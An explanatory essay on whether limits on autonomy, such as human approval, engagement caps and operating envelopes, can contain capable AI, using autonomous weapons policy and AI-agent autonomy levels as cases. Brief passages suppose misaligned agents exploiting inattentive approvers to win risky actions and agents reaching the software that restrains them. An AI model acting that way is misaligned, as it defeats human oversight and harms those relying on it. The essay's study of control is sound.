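# Whether limits on autonomy in deployment can contain highly capable AI systems

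## What an autonomy limit is and how it differs from a capability limit

An autonomy limit is a rule about what an AI system may do without a human. It covers what the system may act against, where, for how long and how often. The people who deploy the system impose the rule, which doesn't change what the system is able to do. A capability limit applies earlier, by stopping anyone from building, training or possessing a system that can do a given thing. Most of the public argument about autonomy limits has concerned weapons. Armed forces have written such rules since 2012, and governments have discussed them under an arms treaty since 2014. Companies that make AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision, now face a similar choice between limiting what an agent is able to do and restricting what it may do alone.

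### An example: the HX-2 drone

The HX-2, a 12-kilogram strike drone from the German company Helsing, shows the difference. It is a loitering munition, which Bode and Watts (2023), in *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability*, define as an expendable uncrewed aircraft that can hover over a target, detect it with sensors and explode into it. UAS Vision's *Update on Helsing HX-2 Current Development Status* describes how a mission runs. A reconnaissance drone or other observer finds a target, and the HX-2 receives its coordinates and a short description, such as a main battle tank in position. The operator gives the launch command, and the drone flies to the area without a pilot, finds the reported target by itself and waits. Once the operator confirms the target, the drone attacks on its own. In the last three seconds it has to correct for wind, its own speed and the target's movement within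 milliseconds, too fast for a person to help.

A Ukrainian crew near the city of Pokrovsk described the same sequence to DW (*AI drones made in Germany see duty on Ukraine's front line*, 2026). The crew's commander said the drone can identify targets on its own but cannot yet tell whether an earlier strike has destroyed them.

Helsing could let the software in its HX-2 strike drone decide whether to attack, according to Calibre Defence's *HX-2 strike drone in test with France, Germany and the UK*. The company leaves that decision to humans for ethical reasons and because Western armed forces ask for that. Janes, a defence publication, similarly inferred from company information that the drone could still search for, identify and engage targets if jamming cut the link to its operator. When Helsing (2024) announced the HX-2, its co-founder Gundbert Scherf spoke of autonomy through software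 "while retaining full human control and oversight".

Capability is what a system can do if nothing restrains it, and autonomy is how far it acts without a human taking part. If Helsing is right about its HX-2 drone, the drone is capable of the whole sequence from search to strike, but an operator confirms the target before the strike. That confirmation step is an autonomy limit. A capability limit would have kept Helsing from fitting the drone with target recognition.

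The drone's capability is uncertain, because most of the evidence comes from Helsing and the crew's commander told DW that the HX-2, like most drones, is vulnerable to electronic warfare. Outsiders also cannot easily establish which limit applied at which time. According to Fiorenza, in *Ukraine conflict*, a Helsing vice-president told journalists in July 2025 that Ukraine would not use the target recognition, to avoid hitting civilian places such as kindergartens. By 2026 the crew near Pokrovsk was using software that picked out targets for the pilot to confirm. The vice-president may have meant only that Ukraine would not let the software strike without a pilot's confirmation. If he meant more than that, the limit changed within about a year.

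### Where the human stands

Military writers classify systems by the human's role. A human is *in the loop* if the system needs that person's approval before each action. A human is *on the loop* if they supervise a system that acts by itself and can stop it. A human is *out of the loop* if nobody approves or supervises the system's choices after activation. The usual example of this last type is the Israeli Harpy, a munition for attacking air defences that can strike without human intervention after launch. Bode and Watts note that it is unclear whether any military has used it that way.

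On these definitions the HX-2's operator is in the loop, but usage varies considerably. UAS Vision reports that Helsing describes the operator as "on the loop", while Calibre Defence connects the same drone with the demand for a "human-in-the-loop". Bode and Watts adapt a scheme in which someone who approves a target the machine has found is "on the loop". They keep "in the loop" for people who deliberate over the target themselves or choose from a list. The difference matters because, although both press the button, someone who confirms the software's choice may bring much less judgement to it than someone who has studied the scene.

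AI can also contribute a great deal without any autonomy. *Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, from the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), gives the example of a vision system that draws an operator's attention to notable objects but cannot respond to them. Software that finds or ranks targets for a human who formally decides is called a *decision-support system*. An autonomy limit that requires only human approval does not restrict such software, however much of the analysis it does.

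### The treaty talks and the law behind them

Governments have worked out autonomy limits in most detail under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts particular kinds of weapon through separate protocols. It has 128 states parties, according to the legal news service JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). They decide by consensus, so any one government can block a decision.

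The parties began informal meetings on lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS) in 2014 and moved them into a formal Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) in 2017 (Congressional Research Service, 2025). In September 2026 the GGE agreed on a set of elements for a possible instrument. In November the parties gave the GGE two more years to develop one and put off deciding whether it will be binding. Løvold (2026) reported from Geneva, in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, that Russia had refused to accept the word "negotiate".

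The talks start from international humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict. IHL obliges attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants and to refrain from attacks whose expected civilian harm would be excessive relative to the military advantage. They must also take precautions, such as checking their targets. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a working draft from December of that year, places these duties on states, parties to a conflict and individuals, "not on machines". A commander therefore has to know enough about what a weapon will do to answer for it, and autonomy limits are meant to make that possible.

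The GGE's definition of LAWS complicates the distinction between capability and autonomy. The version it adopted in September covers any combination of weapons and components "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" with lethal effect and without an operator's intervention. The international lawyer Aurel Sari argues in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) that the word "capable" widens the category significantly, perhaps enough to include sensors that only have the potential to feed into an attack. On a literal reading, an HX-2 might qualify even while its operator confirms every strike, because it could strike without the operator. Bode and Watts instead consider how a munition is used, and write that it does not fit neatly among autonomous weapons when humans release the force.

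### Kinds of autonomy limit

Seven kinds of limit recur in the discussion. Human approval is the one that the HX-2 illustrates. The other six appear in the GGE's December 2025 draft, as measures for weapons that do select and engage targets on their own:

- Human approval: the system may not act until a person confirms the act.
- Target type: the system may engage only certain things, for instance tanks or radars.
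- Area: it may act only inside a defined perimeter.
- Duration: it may act only for a set time.
- Number of engagements: it may strike only so many times before a human has to take part again.
- Ability to switch off: people can deactivate it in time, or it destroys or disables itself.
- No self-modification of the mission: it cannot significantly change its own mission parameters without a human, including by learning as it goes.

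The limits on targets, area, duration and number together make up the *operating envelope*, within which a system may act on its own. Approval requires a person to judge each act before it happens, so its value depends on how good that judgement is at the time. An envelope is instead decided before launch, and it then caps what can go wrong. A munition with one warhead and ten minutes over an empty stretch of road can do only limited damage, even if nobody is watching. But the cap has to apply to the whole operation. Helsing advertises swarms of HX-2 drones under a single operator, and a limit of one strike per drone means little if a hundred are in the air.

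The last two items on the list protect the others. A perimeter does not constrain a system that can redraw it. An off-switch is a fallback for cases that nobody foresaw, though a remote one needs a working link and someone who notices the trouble in time. Jamming can block both approval and remote shutdown, but the drone's onboard limits, such as a timer, would remain.

The December draft was provisional, and its contents changed. The International Committee of the Red Cross's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) asked states to restore a clause, missing from a later version, that limited the targets of LAWS to objects that are military by nature. The December draft also included something close to a capability limit, under which states were to refrain from manufacturing or acquiring LAWS that cannot be used lawfully. Most of the draft's items, however,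 concern use rather than possession.

### Autonomy as a design decision

Graded scales of automation go back to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for operating undersea equipment remotely, according to the *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026). In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) give the fullest account of how autonomy differs from capability in AI agents. They define autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without user involvement, and they treat an agent as capable if it performs well on benchmarks. They argue that autonomy need not rise with capability, since a developer can choose how much an agent does alone even when its abilities and surroundings stay the same.

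They make the case with an imaginary agent that can browse the web, run code and write documents, and that is asked to help a user understand the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. The agent stays the same, and only the user's role changes.

At level 1 the user is an *operator*, who plans and does the research while the agent suggests search terms or summarises a report on request. At level 2 the user is a *collaborator*, who shares a plan and divides the work with the agent and can take over at any point. At level 3 the user is a *consultant*. The agent plans and does the work, asking for the user's expertise and preferences along the way. The user can pause it and request changes but may be unable to take over. At level 4 the user is an *approver*, whom the agent contacts only when it is stuck, needs a password or needs approval for a consequential action. At level 5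 the user is an *observer* with an activity log and an emergency off-switch.

In military terms, level 4 is close to having a human in the loop, at least for actions that require human approval. Level 5 is closer to having a human on the loop than the label "fully autonomous" suggests, because a human can still switch the system off.

Feng and colleagues also distinguish autonomy from agency, which depends partly on the tools an agent has. A program that runs calculations in the background all day, unsupervised, has high autonomy but little agency. An agent that has many tools but keeps asking its user for feedback has high agency and little autonomy. Autonomy limits in the military sense cover both. Requiring approval restricts autonomy as Feng and colleagues define it, while restricting targets or areas is more like taking away tools.

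The ARC framework, a scheme for sorting an organisation's own agents by risk, adopts the five levels. Morris and colleagues, in a 2023 scheme summarised in *Defining AI Agents* (2026), tie autonomy more closely to capability and expect higher levels of autonomy to arrive as capabilities progress. The two positions are partly compatible, because greater capability can make more autonomy possible and tempting without requiring it.

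Feng and colleagues acknowledge several weaknesses in their own autonomy levels. A level 4 agent that can earn money after one simple approval, they write, poses similar risks to a level 5 agent that can earn money on its own. They also worry that users may lose interest and approve whatever appears, and that misaligned agents, whose objectives run against their users', may exploit this to win approval for risky actions. They propose that an outside body issue certificates stating the highest level at which an agent may operate, but a new tool or environment can invalidate the certificate.

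One proposed test of an agent's autonomy level may not distinguish an autonomy limit from a capability limit. An evaluator runs the agent without a user, then adds human involvement step by step until the agent succeeds often enough. The least involvement that suffices determines the level. An agent that fails alone because it is waiting for permission could then get the same rating as one that fails because it isn't good enough, and a regulator would want to know the reason for the failure.

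So autonomy limits and capability limits are distinct by definition, and the HX-2 shows that engineers can build a system that separates them. We need evidence to know whether that separation holds in practice, when people are tired, hurried or under fire.

### Three views and four disputed points

Governments and researchers have drawn three conclusions about such limits. The first is that limits on use are enough, and that existing law and national rules, such as the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, can supply them. JURIST reported that at the November conference Russia argued that international humanitarian law already governs these weapons, and the United States preferred voluntary norms to treaty prohibitions. The second, held by the ICRC and many other governments, is that limits on use need a binding treaty behind them; the ICRC also wants an outright ban on autonomous weapons that target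 people. The third is that capability itself must be restricted, because people who have an ability will eventually use it. A 2023 post on the ICRC's blog argued for binding rules, but it also supported this third view by noting that parties to a conflict may come to use even a latent capability for a perceived battlefield advantage. The three views disagree on whether human approval bounds the harm when AI has done the analysis, whether limits survive operational pressure, whether anyone other than the operator can verify that a limit is being kept, and whether limits designed for weapons work for general-purpose AI agents.

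## The view that limits on use are enough

The United States has worked out this view in unusual detail. It holds that the law of armed conflict already binds everyone who plans, orders or carries out an attack, whatever weapon they use. It therefore argues that a military can keep even a very capable weapon within the law by testing it thoroughly and restricting how its forces use it, without new treaty prohibitions.

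The American rules are in Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced a version from November 2012. The new version is nine pages longer and has a flowchart and a working group to help officials through the process. Experts told Breaking Defense (2023) that it adds no major new limits. Garamone (2023) also wrote in the department's announcement, *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*, that the core was unchanged. The directive is internal policy, so the department can rewrite it. A presidential memorandum ordered a rapid update in June 2026, according to a letter from US senator Ruben Gallego (2026).

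### How the Pentagon classifies weapons

The Department of Defense classifies a weapon mainly by what its operator decides, however sophisticated its technology is. An *autonomous weapon system*, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Some are *operator-supervised*, meaning a person can stop them before they do unacceptable damage. A *semi-autonomous* weapon engages only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected, but it may find and rank candidates, time the shot and steer itself to the target.

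A specific group means something like one particular formation of enemy tanks, not all tanks of one model. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) compares two anti-radar weapons that fall on either side of this line. The American HARM missile is semi-autonomous. It flies for only about four and a half minutes and can barely search, so an operator has to launch it at a known or likely radar. The Israeli Harpy can search for more than two and a half hours, so its operator needs to know only roughly where radars might be. Scharre classes it as fully autonomous, although both weapons could use the same sensor and targeting software.

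If the American military bought Helsing's HX-2 drone, the drone would probably count as semi-autonomous, because an operator confirms the target before each strike. The directive defines an autonomous weapon by what it "can" do, so a literal reading might cover the drone anyway. But the directive's flowchart lets a weapon skip senior review if it is "only intended to be used as a semi-autonomous weapon system". Removing the confirmation step would make the drone an autonomous weapon and usually require a review by senior officials. Commanders are not allowed to make that change on their own authority.

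The directive does not cover cyber tools, unarmed platforms, mines, manually guided munitions, or anything that is not a weapon system. Michael Horowitz, who then ran the Pentagon office responsible for the policy, said that other policies already governed cyber systems, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023). A planning program that suggests targets to staff officers but is not part of a weapon also seems to fall outside the directive.

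### What the human has to judge

Designers of a weapon must make sure that commanders and operators can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) quotes a US government paper from August 2018 that calls "appropriate" a flexible term. The right level can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of the same weapon.

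People do not have to exercise this judgement at the moment of firing. The Congressional Research Service (2026) explains that someone has to judge the surroundings and choose to send the weapon in, but after that it may act by itself. Officials sometimes describe the policy as stricter. In June 2026 a Defense Department official told the news site NOTUS (*The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*) that, under the directive, a human operator has always been in the loop. The directive's text doesn't support this, because it defines weapons that select and engage targets with no further human input and explains how the armed services can seek approval for them.

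Supporters of the flexible standard think any fixed standard would be wrong for many weapons. In the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026), Gerald Mako and Aasim Al-Thani write that a system defending against drones in a high-threat area may need less real-time human input than a loitering munition in a city. Using the same threshold for both could make the drone defense too slow or require too little human input for the munition.

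The United States also argues that the law of armed conflict already requires human judgement where it matters most, in the duties that protect civilians. Commanders and operators remain accountable for the result. The United States adds that fixed standards would put its forces at a disadvantage against opponents who ignore those standards.

Because the directive sets no minimum level of judgement, it is hard to show that a commander has used too little. A Lieber Institute paper sees operational advantages in the American approach but warns that the standard may become "more formal than substantive" unless the United States adds safeguards, such as minimum review procedures and tighter control over high-risk functions.

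Some of the supporting duties are more concrete. A weapon's controls must make clear which actions the operator performs and which the system performs, show the system's status, and give operators a clear way to switch functions on and off. The armed services must certify that operators have trained on the system and know its limits.

### Testing, review and exceptions

The Department of Defense requires enough testing and training to give "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will complete its engagements within a time and area consistent with what the commander and operator intend. If it can't, the weapon must end the engagement or get more input from an operator before continuing.

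Suppose a commander sends a munition to search a valley for twenty minutes. If it finds nothing in that time, it has to stop or ask the operator for instructions. The department sets no figures, so the commander decides how strict the limits on time and area are. Losing contact with the operator does not by itself trigger the rule, so an approved autonomous weapon cut off by jamming could keep attacking within those limits.

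Before forces use a weapon, testers must try it under realistic conditions, against opponents who adapt and take countermeasures. They must also look for unexpected behaviour that emerges from the system as a whole. Later software changes need further tests to show that the safety features still work. The department also wants proof that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly enough to correct faults that appear in operation.

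Most autonomous weapons then need two approvals, each from three senior officials. The first comes before formal development, from the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. They check that the design leaves room for human judgement, keeps to the intended time and area, takes account of risks to people and objects that are not targets, and limits the consequences of failure. They also require a test plan and a preliminary legal review.

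In the review before fielding, the under secretary for acquisition takes the place of the under secretary for research. At this stage the officials look for test evidence, where earlier they could accept a plan, and they need a completed legal review. If the weapon's algorithms, missions, targets or surroundings change substantially, it must go through both reviews again. But formal development begins only after early work to mature the technology, so engineers can create much of the capability before anyone has to ask for approval.

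Four kinds of weapon do not need this senior review, although the ordinary rules on testing and legality still apply to them:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend crewed bases, ships or vehicles against sudden or overwhelming attacks, and that fire only at objects;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend drones and other uncrewed vehicles, again only against objects;
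- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against objects.

An autonomous weapon that selects people as lethal targets therefore needs senior review, but the directive does not ban it.

The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the senior review "in cases of urgent military need", but the Pentagon must still test the weapon, allow for human judgement and obey the law of war. According to the Congressional Research Service, Congress now requires the Pentagon to report each waiver, and to report every year until 2029 on the autonomous weapons it has approved and deployed.

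The written procedure is demanding, but there is little public evidence of how it works in practice. Human Rights Watch (2023) cites a 2019 finding that no weapon was known to have gone through the senior review. When campaigners asked about this in January 2023, a Pentagon official declined to comment on individual weapons. The review may have discouraged the services from proposing risky weapons, or they may have had none that needed it. Either way, the public record up to 2023 contains no case in which the review stopped or changed a weapon.

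### The claim that capable weapons do less harm

The United States argued in a March 2018 paper, which the Congressional Research Service quotes, that automated functions for identifying, tracking and selecting targets can make strikes more accurate and reduce the risk to civilians. On this view, a rule that kept such functions out of weapons could lead to more civilian deaths.

This view has some merit. Landmines are among the simplest weapons, and they cannot distinguish a soldier from a child. Precision-guided munitions are far more sophisticated, and Scharre writes that they have dramatically reduced civilian casualties. He also expects machines to outperform people at many military tasks under normal conditions.

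Scharre also recounts an American attack in Serbia on 17 April 1999. The crew of an F-15E fighter launched a bomb at the reported position of a mobile radar. The bomb had an infrared camera, and an officer in the aircraft could steer it in flight. Twelve seconds before impact the picture sharpened, and the crew saw what looked like a church steeple. With three seconds left, the officer steered the bomb into an empty field. An unguided bomb would have kept falling towards the church.

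The camera and the steering made it possible to spare the church, but a person had to recognise the problem and decide that the target was not worth the risk. Scharre separates three jobs the crew was doing at once: guiding the weapon, making the moral decision, and acting as a *fail-safe*, someone who can step in when things go wrong. Software can often take over the guiding, and may do it better. He thinks the other two jobs are much harder to automate. So the example supports adding capability to human judgement more than replacing that judgement.

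Greater accuracy also lowers the average harm without ruling out severe harm on a single day. Scharre imagines an autonomous weapon that tests show has a 1 in 10,000 chance of attacking friendly forces in any encounter. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence batteries could have encountered friendly aircraft millions of times. One million encounters at that rate would produce about 100 wrongful attacks. Cutting the error rate tenfold would reduce the number to about 10, but it would return to about 100 if commanders responded by using the weapon ten times as much.

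Software errors also tend to repeat. Different people in the same situation make different mistakes, and Scharre thinks this diversity protects an army from thousands of soldiers making the same one. Identical copies of a program lack that diversity, so a fleet of autonomous weapons could have a better average record than human soldiers and still fail all at once. Accuracy alone doesn't deal with that possibility, so the Pentagon's supporters also need limits on use.

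### Guns that fire without waiting for approval

Supporters of limits on use can point to decades of experience with defensive guns. The Phalanx, a radar-guided gun used on US Navy ships since about 1980, can detect, track and fire at an incoming missile by itself. The crew supervises the gun and can stop it, but in automatic mode it fires without waiting for approval, because there may be only seconds to react. In 2016, Scharre counted at least 30 countries that had automated defences with a similar supervised mode.

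A land-based version of the Phalanx is part of C-RAM, an American system that protects bases from rockets, artillery shells and mortar rounds. C-RAM's radars find and track the incoming round, and its software marks out areas around friendly aircraft where the gun may not fire. A person then checks that the target is a rocket or mortar round and that no friendly aircraft is in the way, and presses a button to authorise the shot. Scharre likes this arrangement because the two safeguards fail in different ways. The software tracks aircraft more reliably than a person could, while the person can react to situations nobody programmed for.

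These guns act far faster than humans can, and armed forces have accepted them because their use is so tightly restricted. Scharre lists three restrictions on the supervised systems: they defend places or vehicles with people in them, they fire at objects and never at people, and their operators can physically reach them and shut them down. Physical access matters because an attacker who hacked a remote link could both take over the weapon and lock out its supervisors.

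The record is encouraging, but it covers a narrow task. An incoming missile is easier to recognise than a fighter in a town, and few civilians are likely to be near it. Supervision has failed in air defence too, as when Patriot batteries shot down a British and an American aircraft in 2003. The Pentagon's exemptions also go beyond the restrictions Scharre describes, covering weapons that defend a base from elsewhere and weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles. In both cases, there may be nobody close enough to shut the weapon down by hand.

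### Why a military might keep to its own rules

Internal rules are only useful if people follow them, and armed forces have a selfish reason to do so. A weapon that attacks the wrong target may kill the soldiers who launched it. Horowitz told NOTUS that he was not very worried about changes to the directive, because he trusted the military to prioritise reliable weapons. The Arms Control Association's *Stopping ‘Killer Robots’* calls for a ban on autonomous weapons but accepts that the risk of rapid attacks on friendly forces encourages militaries to keep humans involved as a fail-safe.

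American submarines show how much good procedure can achieve. According to testimony that Scharre quotes, the US Navy lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat between 1915 and 1963. After the USS *Thresher* sank in 1963, the navy introduced SUBSAFE, a programme of strict checks on design, materials, construction and testing. Over the next forty years it lost one submarine, which did not have SUBSAFE certification.

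Scharre doubts that every force using autonomous weapons could match this. Submariners are a small and unusual community, and even the American armed forces do not apply the same standards everywhere. In 2007 a US bomber crew flew between two air bases without knowing that six nuclear weapons were on board. If people can become careless with nuclear weapons, they may be even more careless with weapons that have a reputation for precision. Self-interest is also a weaker safeguard for foreign civilians than for a military's own troops.

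### Putting a ceiling on the harm

The best argument for limits on use holds even if weapons are inaccurate or fail often. Scharre, who led the group that drafted the 2012 directive, assumes that weapons will sometimes fail, drawing on the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of *normal accidents*. In a complex system whose parts affect one another quickly, small faults can combine in ways that nobody foresaw. Testing makes such accidents rarer, but given enough time some will happen. The practical question is then how much damage a weapon can do before someone stops it, which Scharre calls its *damage potential*.

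He says that this depends on how dangerous each engagement is, how fast the weapon attacks, how long people take to correct it, how much ammunition it carries and how far it can reach. Because identical weapons share their faults, he adds that militaries must consider the total for all weapons of that type in operation. Scharre gives no formula, but multiplying the main quantities gives a ceiling:

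**Maximum harm before correction = N × r × t × h**

In the worst case, every engagement hits the wrong target and the total harm is *N* × *r* × *t* × *h*, where *N* is the number of systems that share the fault, *r* is the number of engagements per minute for each system, *t* is the number of minutes until a human stops them, and *h* is the harm per engagement. If each system can make only *c* engagements before a human has to take part again, and *c* is smaller than *r* × *t*, the maximum harm falls to *N* × *c* × *h*.

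In an imaginary case, a fault makes an air-defence battery fire at friendly aircraft every 10 seconds. Its crew stops it after 60 seconds and 6 engagements. A cap of 2 engagements would have prevented the other 4. Fifty batteries with the same fault and the same cap would make 100 engagements in total.

| Wrong engagements | No cap | Cap of 2 per battery |
|---|---|---|
| One battery, 1 minute to stop it | 6 | 2 |
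| One battery, 5 minutes to stop it | 30 | 2 |
| Fifty batteries, 1 minute to stop them | 300 | 100 |

If each wrong engagement kills at most two people, the harm in the last row is at most 600 deaths without the cap and 200 with it.

The middle row shows why a cap is useful. It stops the battery after two shots even if the crew is asleep, whereas the harm would otherwise grow for as long as the crew failed to react. The ceiling also doesn't depend on how intelligent the weapon is, so a much more capable battery with the same missiles and the same cap could still make only two engagements. In this sense, limits on use might contain a capable system.

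The last row shows that a cap on each weapon does not change *N*, so a fault in fifty batteries is still fifty times as bad as a fault in one. A military could respond by setting a cap for the whole force, introducing new software in a few batteries at a time, or running different software in different units. The Pentagon's reviewers have to consider whether a design limits the consequences of failure, but their criteria do not include the combined consequences across every weapon that shares the same software.

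Scharre's anti-radar weapons show how the other terms vary. A HARM or a Harpy carries a single warhead, so a faulty one can attack the wrong target at most once. But the Harpy has more than thirty times as long as the HARM to come across something it misidentifies, and its operator may be unable to recall it. Scharre then imagines an autonomous drone that carries several missiles and stays in the air for 8 to 24 hours. It could keep attacking the wrong targets until it ran out of ammunition. If the same drone had to radio for approval before each attack, its operator could refuse further attacks after the first mistake.

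Scharre uses this reasoning to argue for caution. He writes that an autonomous weapon has a higher damage potential than an equivalent semi-autonomous one, so the military need for it would have to be "quite high" to justify the risk. He still accepts that forces could lawfully use some autonomous weapons against military vehicles where there are no civilians, if they restricted the weapons enough in time and space. The calculation therefore supports a conditional version of the American view, in which limits on use can be enough if they hold and the maximum damage they allow is acceptable.

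### What the ceiling depends on

A limit holds only if something other than the faulty system enforces it. If the targeting software counts its own shots, a fault that makes it fire wrongly may also make it miscount. A separate device that cuts power to the gun after two shots would avoid this problem. Stock exchanges have a similar safeguard. After the crash of May 2010, when the Dow Jones fell by nearly 10 percent within minutes, US regulators pursued "circuit breakers" that halt trading when prices drop too fast, whatever the traders' programs are doing. Scharre points out that war has no outside regulator to call a halt, so each military has to build its own safeguards and leave them switched on.

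Two of the disputes over autonomy limits concern this premise. One, about operational pressure, is whether commanders will keep a limit in place when lifting it would help them win. The other, about verification, is whether anyone outside the military can tell if the limit is still there.

The ceiling also depends on knowing the harm per engagement. For a munition, warhead size gives a reasonable first estimate, but it can mislead. Scharre describes an autonomous drone on patrol during a crisis that attacks a genuine enemy target before anyone has decided to start fighting. Such an attack could lead to a very large war even if the explosion itself was small.

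The main difficulty for this view is that a single act by a general-purpose AI agent, such as sending a message or running a command on a server, has no built-in limit on its consequences. A weapon's damage, by comparison, is limited by the size of its warhead. Agents also make independent enforcement harder, because an agent that works on computers may be able to reach the software meant to restrain it.

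Finally, a human has to be able to notice the fault, understand it and act in time. That can take far longer than a minute. During the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, trained operators in a control room with some 2,000 alarms took two hours and twenty minutes to discover that a valve had stuck open. In that time, an uncapped battery firing every 10 seconds would make 840 engagements if it had enough ammunition.

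The dispute about human approval concerns this ability to intervene. Under a cap, the battery pauses after two shots and a person decides whether it fires again. If that person trusts the system and keeps authorising two more shots, the harm continues to grow.

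## The view that limits on use need binding prohibitions

The American case relies on militaries keeping to limits they set for themselves. The Pentagon can rewrite Directive 3000.09, and the directive binds no other country's forces. The ICRC, the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots and a large group of governments want to put such limits into a treaty and to ban weapons that no commander could keep within them.

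The two sides disagree less than they appear to in public. Both want commanders to restrict an autonomous weapon's targets and its time and area of operation, and the treaty's main supporters do not ask for a ban on every weapon that picks its own targets. The two sides disagree about whether a state should be free to drop the restrictions.

Supporters of a treaty think states are already starting to drop limits on use. The guns that defend ships and bases work under tight constraints, but the ICRC (2026) sees a trend towards looser limits on where such weapons operate and what they attack. It warns that this trend, together with swarms and the use of AI in targeting, could erode the protection humanitarian law gives.

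If the limits were in a treaty, a commander who removed one would be breaking the law, and no official could waive a limit for urgent military need unless the treaty allowed it. The treaty would also bind opposing forces that had joined. This partly answers the American worry about fighting opponents who ignore fixed standards, but an opponent could join and cheat, and the drafts that governments have discussed don't provide for outside inspectors.

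### Prohibiting some weapons and regulating the rest

The usual proposal is a *two-tier approach*, which would prohibit some autonomous weapons and restrict the use of the rest. Human Rights Watch, a co-founder of Stop Killer Robots, proposes prohibiting autonomous weapons that inherently operate without meaningful human control and those that target people. It would allow other autonomous weapons only under meaningful human control.

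Supporters want prohibitions because no restriction on use would be enough for some weapons. One example would be a munition that keeps learning during a two-hour flight, so that by the end nobody can predict what it will treat as a target. Even if its commander shortened the flight or shrank the search area, there would be no sound basis for the comparison the law requires between expected civilian harm and military advantage. Part III, paragraph 2 of the December 2025 draft from the GGE on LAWS would prohibit states from using such weapons, which it describes as LAWS whose effects in an attack "cannot be anticipated and limited" as humanitarian law requires.

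The December draft also prohibited LAWS that are inherently indiscriminate or that cause unnecessary suffering, as well as attacks on civilians. All of this is already illegal with any weapon. A treaty with only these prohibitions would formally have two tiers, but it would place no new limits on a state that already obeys the law.

### The ICRC's two additions

In August 2026 the ICRC endorsed the GGE's latest draft as a basis for negotiations but proposed two additions so that the text would not "merely restate the provisions of IHL".

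One proposed ban would prohibit states from developing or using LAWS that target people. It covers weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", wording much like the definition of a mine in the 1997 treaty that bans anti-personnel mines. It also covers any weapon whose *target profile*, the pattern it is set to detect in its sensor data, represents a person. An autonomous weapon could still attack a crewed tank, because its target profile would represent the tank.

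The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which an autonomous weapon could attack people without a significant risk of breaking the law. Humanitarian law protects civilians and fighters who are wounded, sick or surrendering, and a soldier can surrender within seconds by dropping a rifle and raising both hands. The ICRC adds that police and security forces might acquire these weapons, though human rights law allows them to use force only as a last resort, when absolutely necessary. Armed groups and criminals might also acquire the weapons.

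Better software could weaken the argument about surrender. If machines became better than frightened soldiers at recognising when someone is surrendering, a ban on targeting people might lead to more deaths. The arguments about policing and proliferation would remain, because more accurate weapons would be just as useful to someone who wants to murder people.

The other addition would restrict LAWS to "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, missiles, military radars and warships. The law also lets forces attack civilian objects that have become military objectives through their use, purpose or location. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then goes back to carrying civilians. If a commander launches an autonomous weapon at such a bus and the weapon takes twenty minutes to find it, the soldiers may have got off by then. A tank is much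 less likely to have become a civilian object in that time.

This rule would be simple to state, but it would have a military disadvantage. An army fighting a militia that travels in pick-up trucks could not use autonomous weapons against the trucks, even in an empty desert. It would have to use weapons whose operators select each target.

The proposal to restrict LAWS to military objects would limit only autonomy, whereas the proposed ban on targeting people is partly a capability limit because it would extend to development.

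### Twelve years of talks

In 2019, five years into the talks, the GGE agreed on eleven guiding principles, including that humanitarian law applies fully to these weapons and that humans remain responsible for decisions to use them. The principles are not binding, but the December 2025 draft still contains their statement that accountability "cannot be transferred to machines".

China proposed its own, very narrow ban. In a 2022 working paper, it separated "unacceptable" autonomous weapons from acceptable ones and listed five features of the unacceptable kind: they are lethal, act without human control throughout the mission, cannot be stopped once started, kill indiscriminately, and learn in ways that go beyond what people expect. If a weapon needs all five features to be unacceptable, a working off-switch is enough to make it acceptable. Few armed forces would want a weapon with all five,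 so China could support such a ban with little effect on its own plans.

In 2023 the CCW's members gave the GGE three years to formulate elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature". This phrase allowed states that wanted a treaty and states that opposed one to work on the same text. The Chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, introduced a rolling text in 2024 and kept revising it. By March 2026 he was calling progress on rules urgent (Le Poidevin, 2026, *Progress on rules for lethal autonomous weapons urgently needed*, Reuters).

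### The drafts of December 2025 and July 2026

The December draft from the GGE on LAWS used its firmest wording, "It is prohibited", for the rules that added least to existing law. Paragraph 6 called "context-appropriate human judgement and control" necessary for keeping LAWS within the law, but paragraph 7 listed the practical limits only as measures that states "should" take. Stop Killer Robots' *Box IV* (2026), a statement to the GGE in March, criticised a similar weakness in the part on testing and training. The draft asked for those steps "in addition to" states' legal obligations, while the campaign wanted to make them legal obligations.

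The five measures in paragraph 7 also leave commanders a lot of room:

- **A** calls for a responsible chain of command and for a human to assess the legal obligations, particularly as they concern the effects of identifying, selecting and engaging targets. It does not require anyone to check each target, so a commander might satisfy it with one assessment before launch.
- **B** asks states to ensure that the people responsible can anticipate and control the weapon's effects, including by restricting target types, duration, area and the number of engagements. It sets no figures.
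- **C** would stop a weapon from "significantly" modifying its mission parameters without a human. Smaller changes would be allowed.
- **D** calls for timely deactivation "and/or" a mechanism for self-destruction or self-deactivation. A timer on board could therefore replace a remote off-switch.
- **E** would confine LAWS to a defined perimeter and to military objects.

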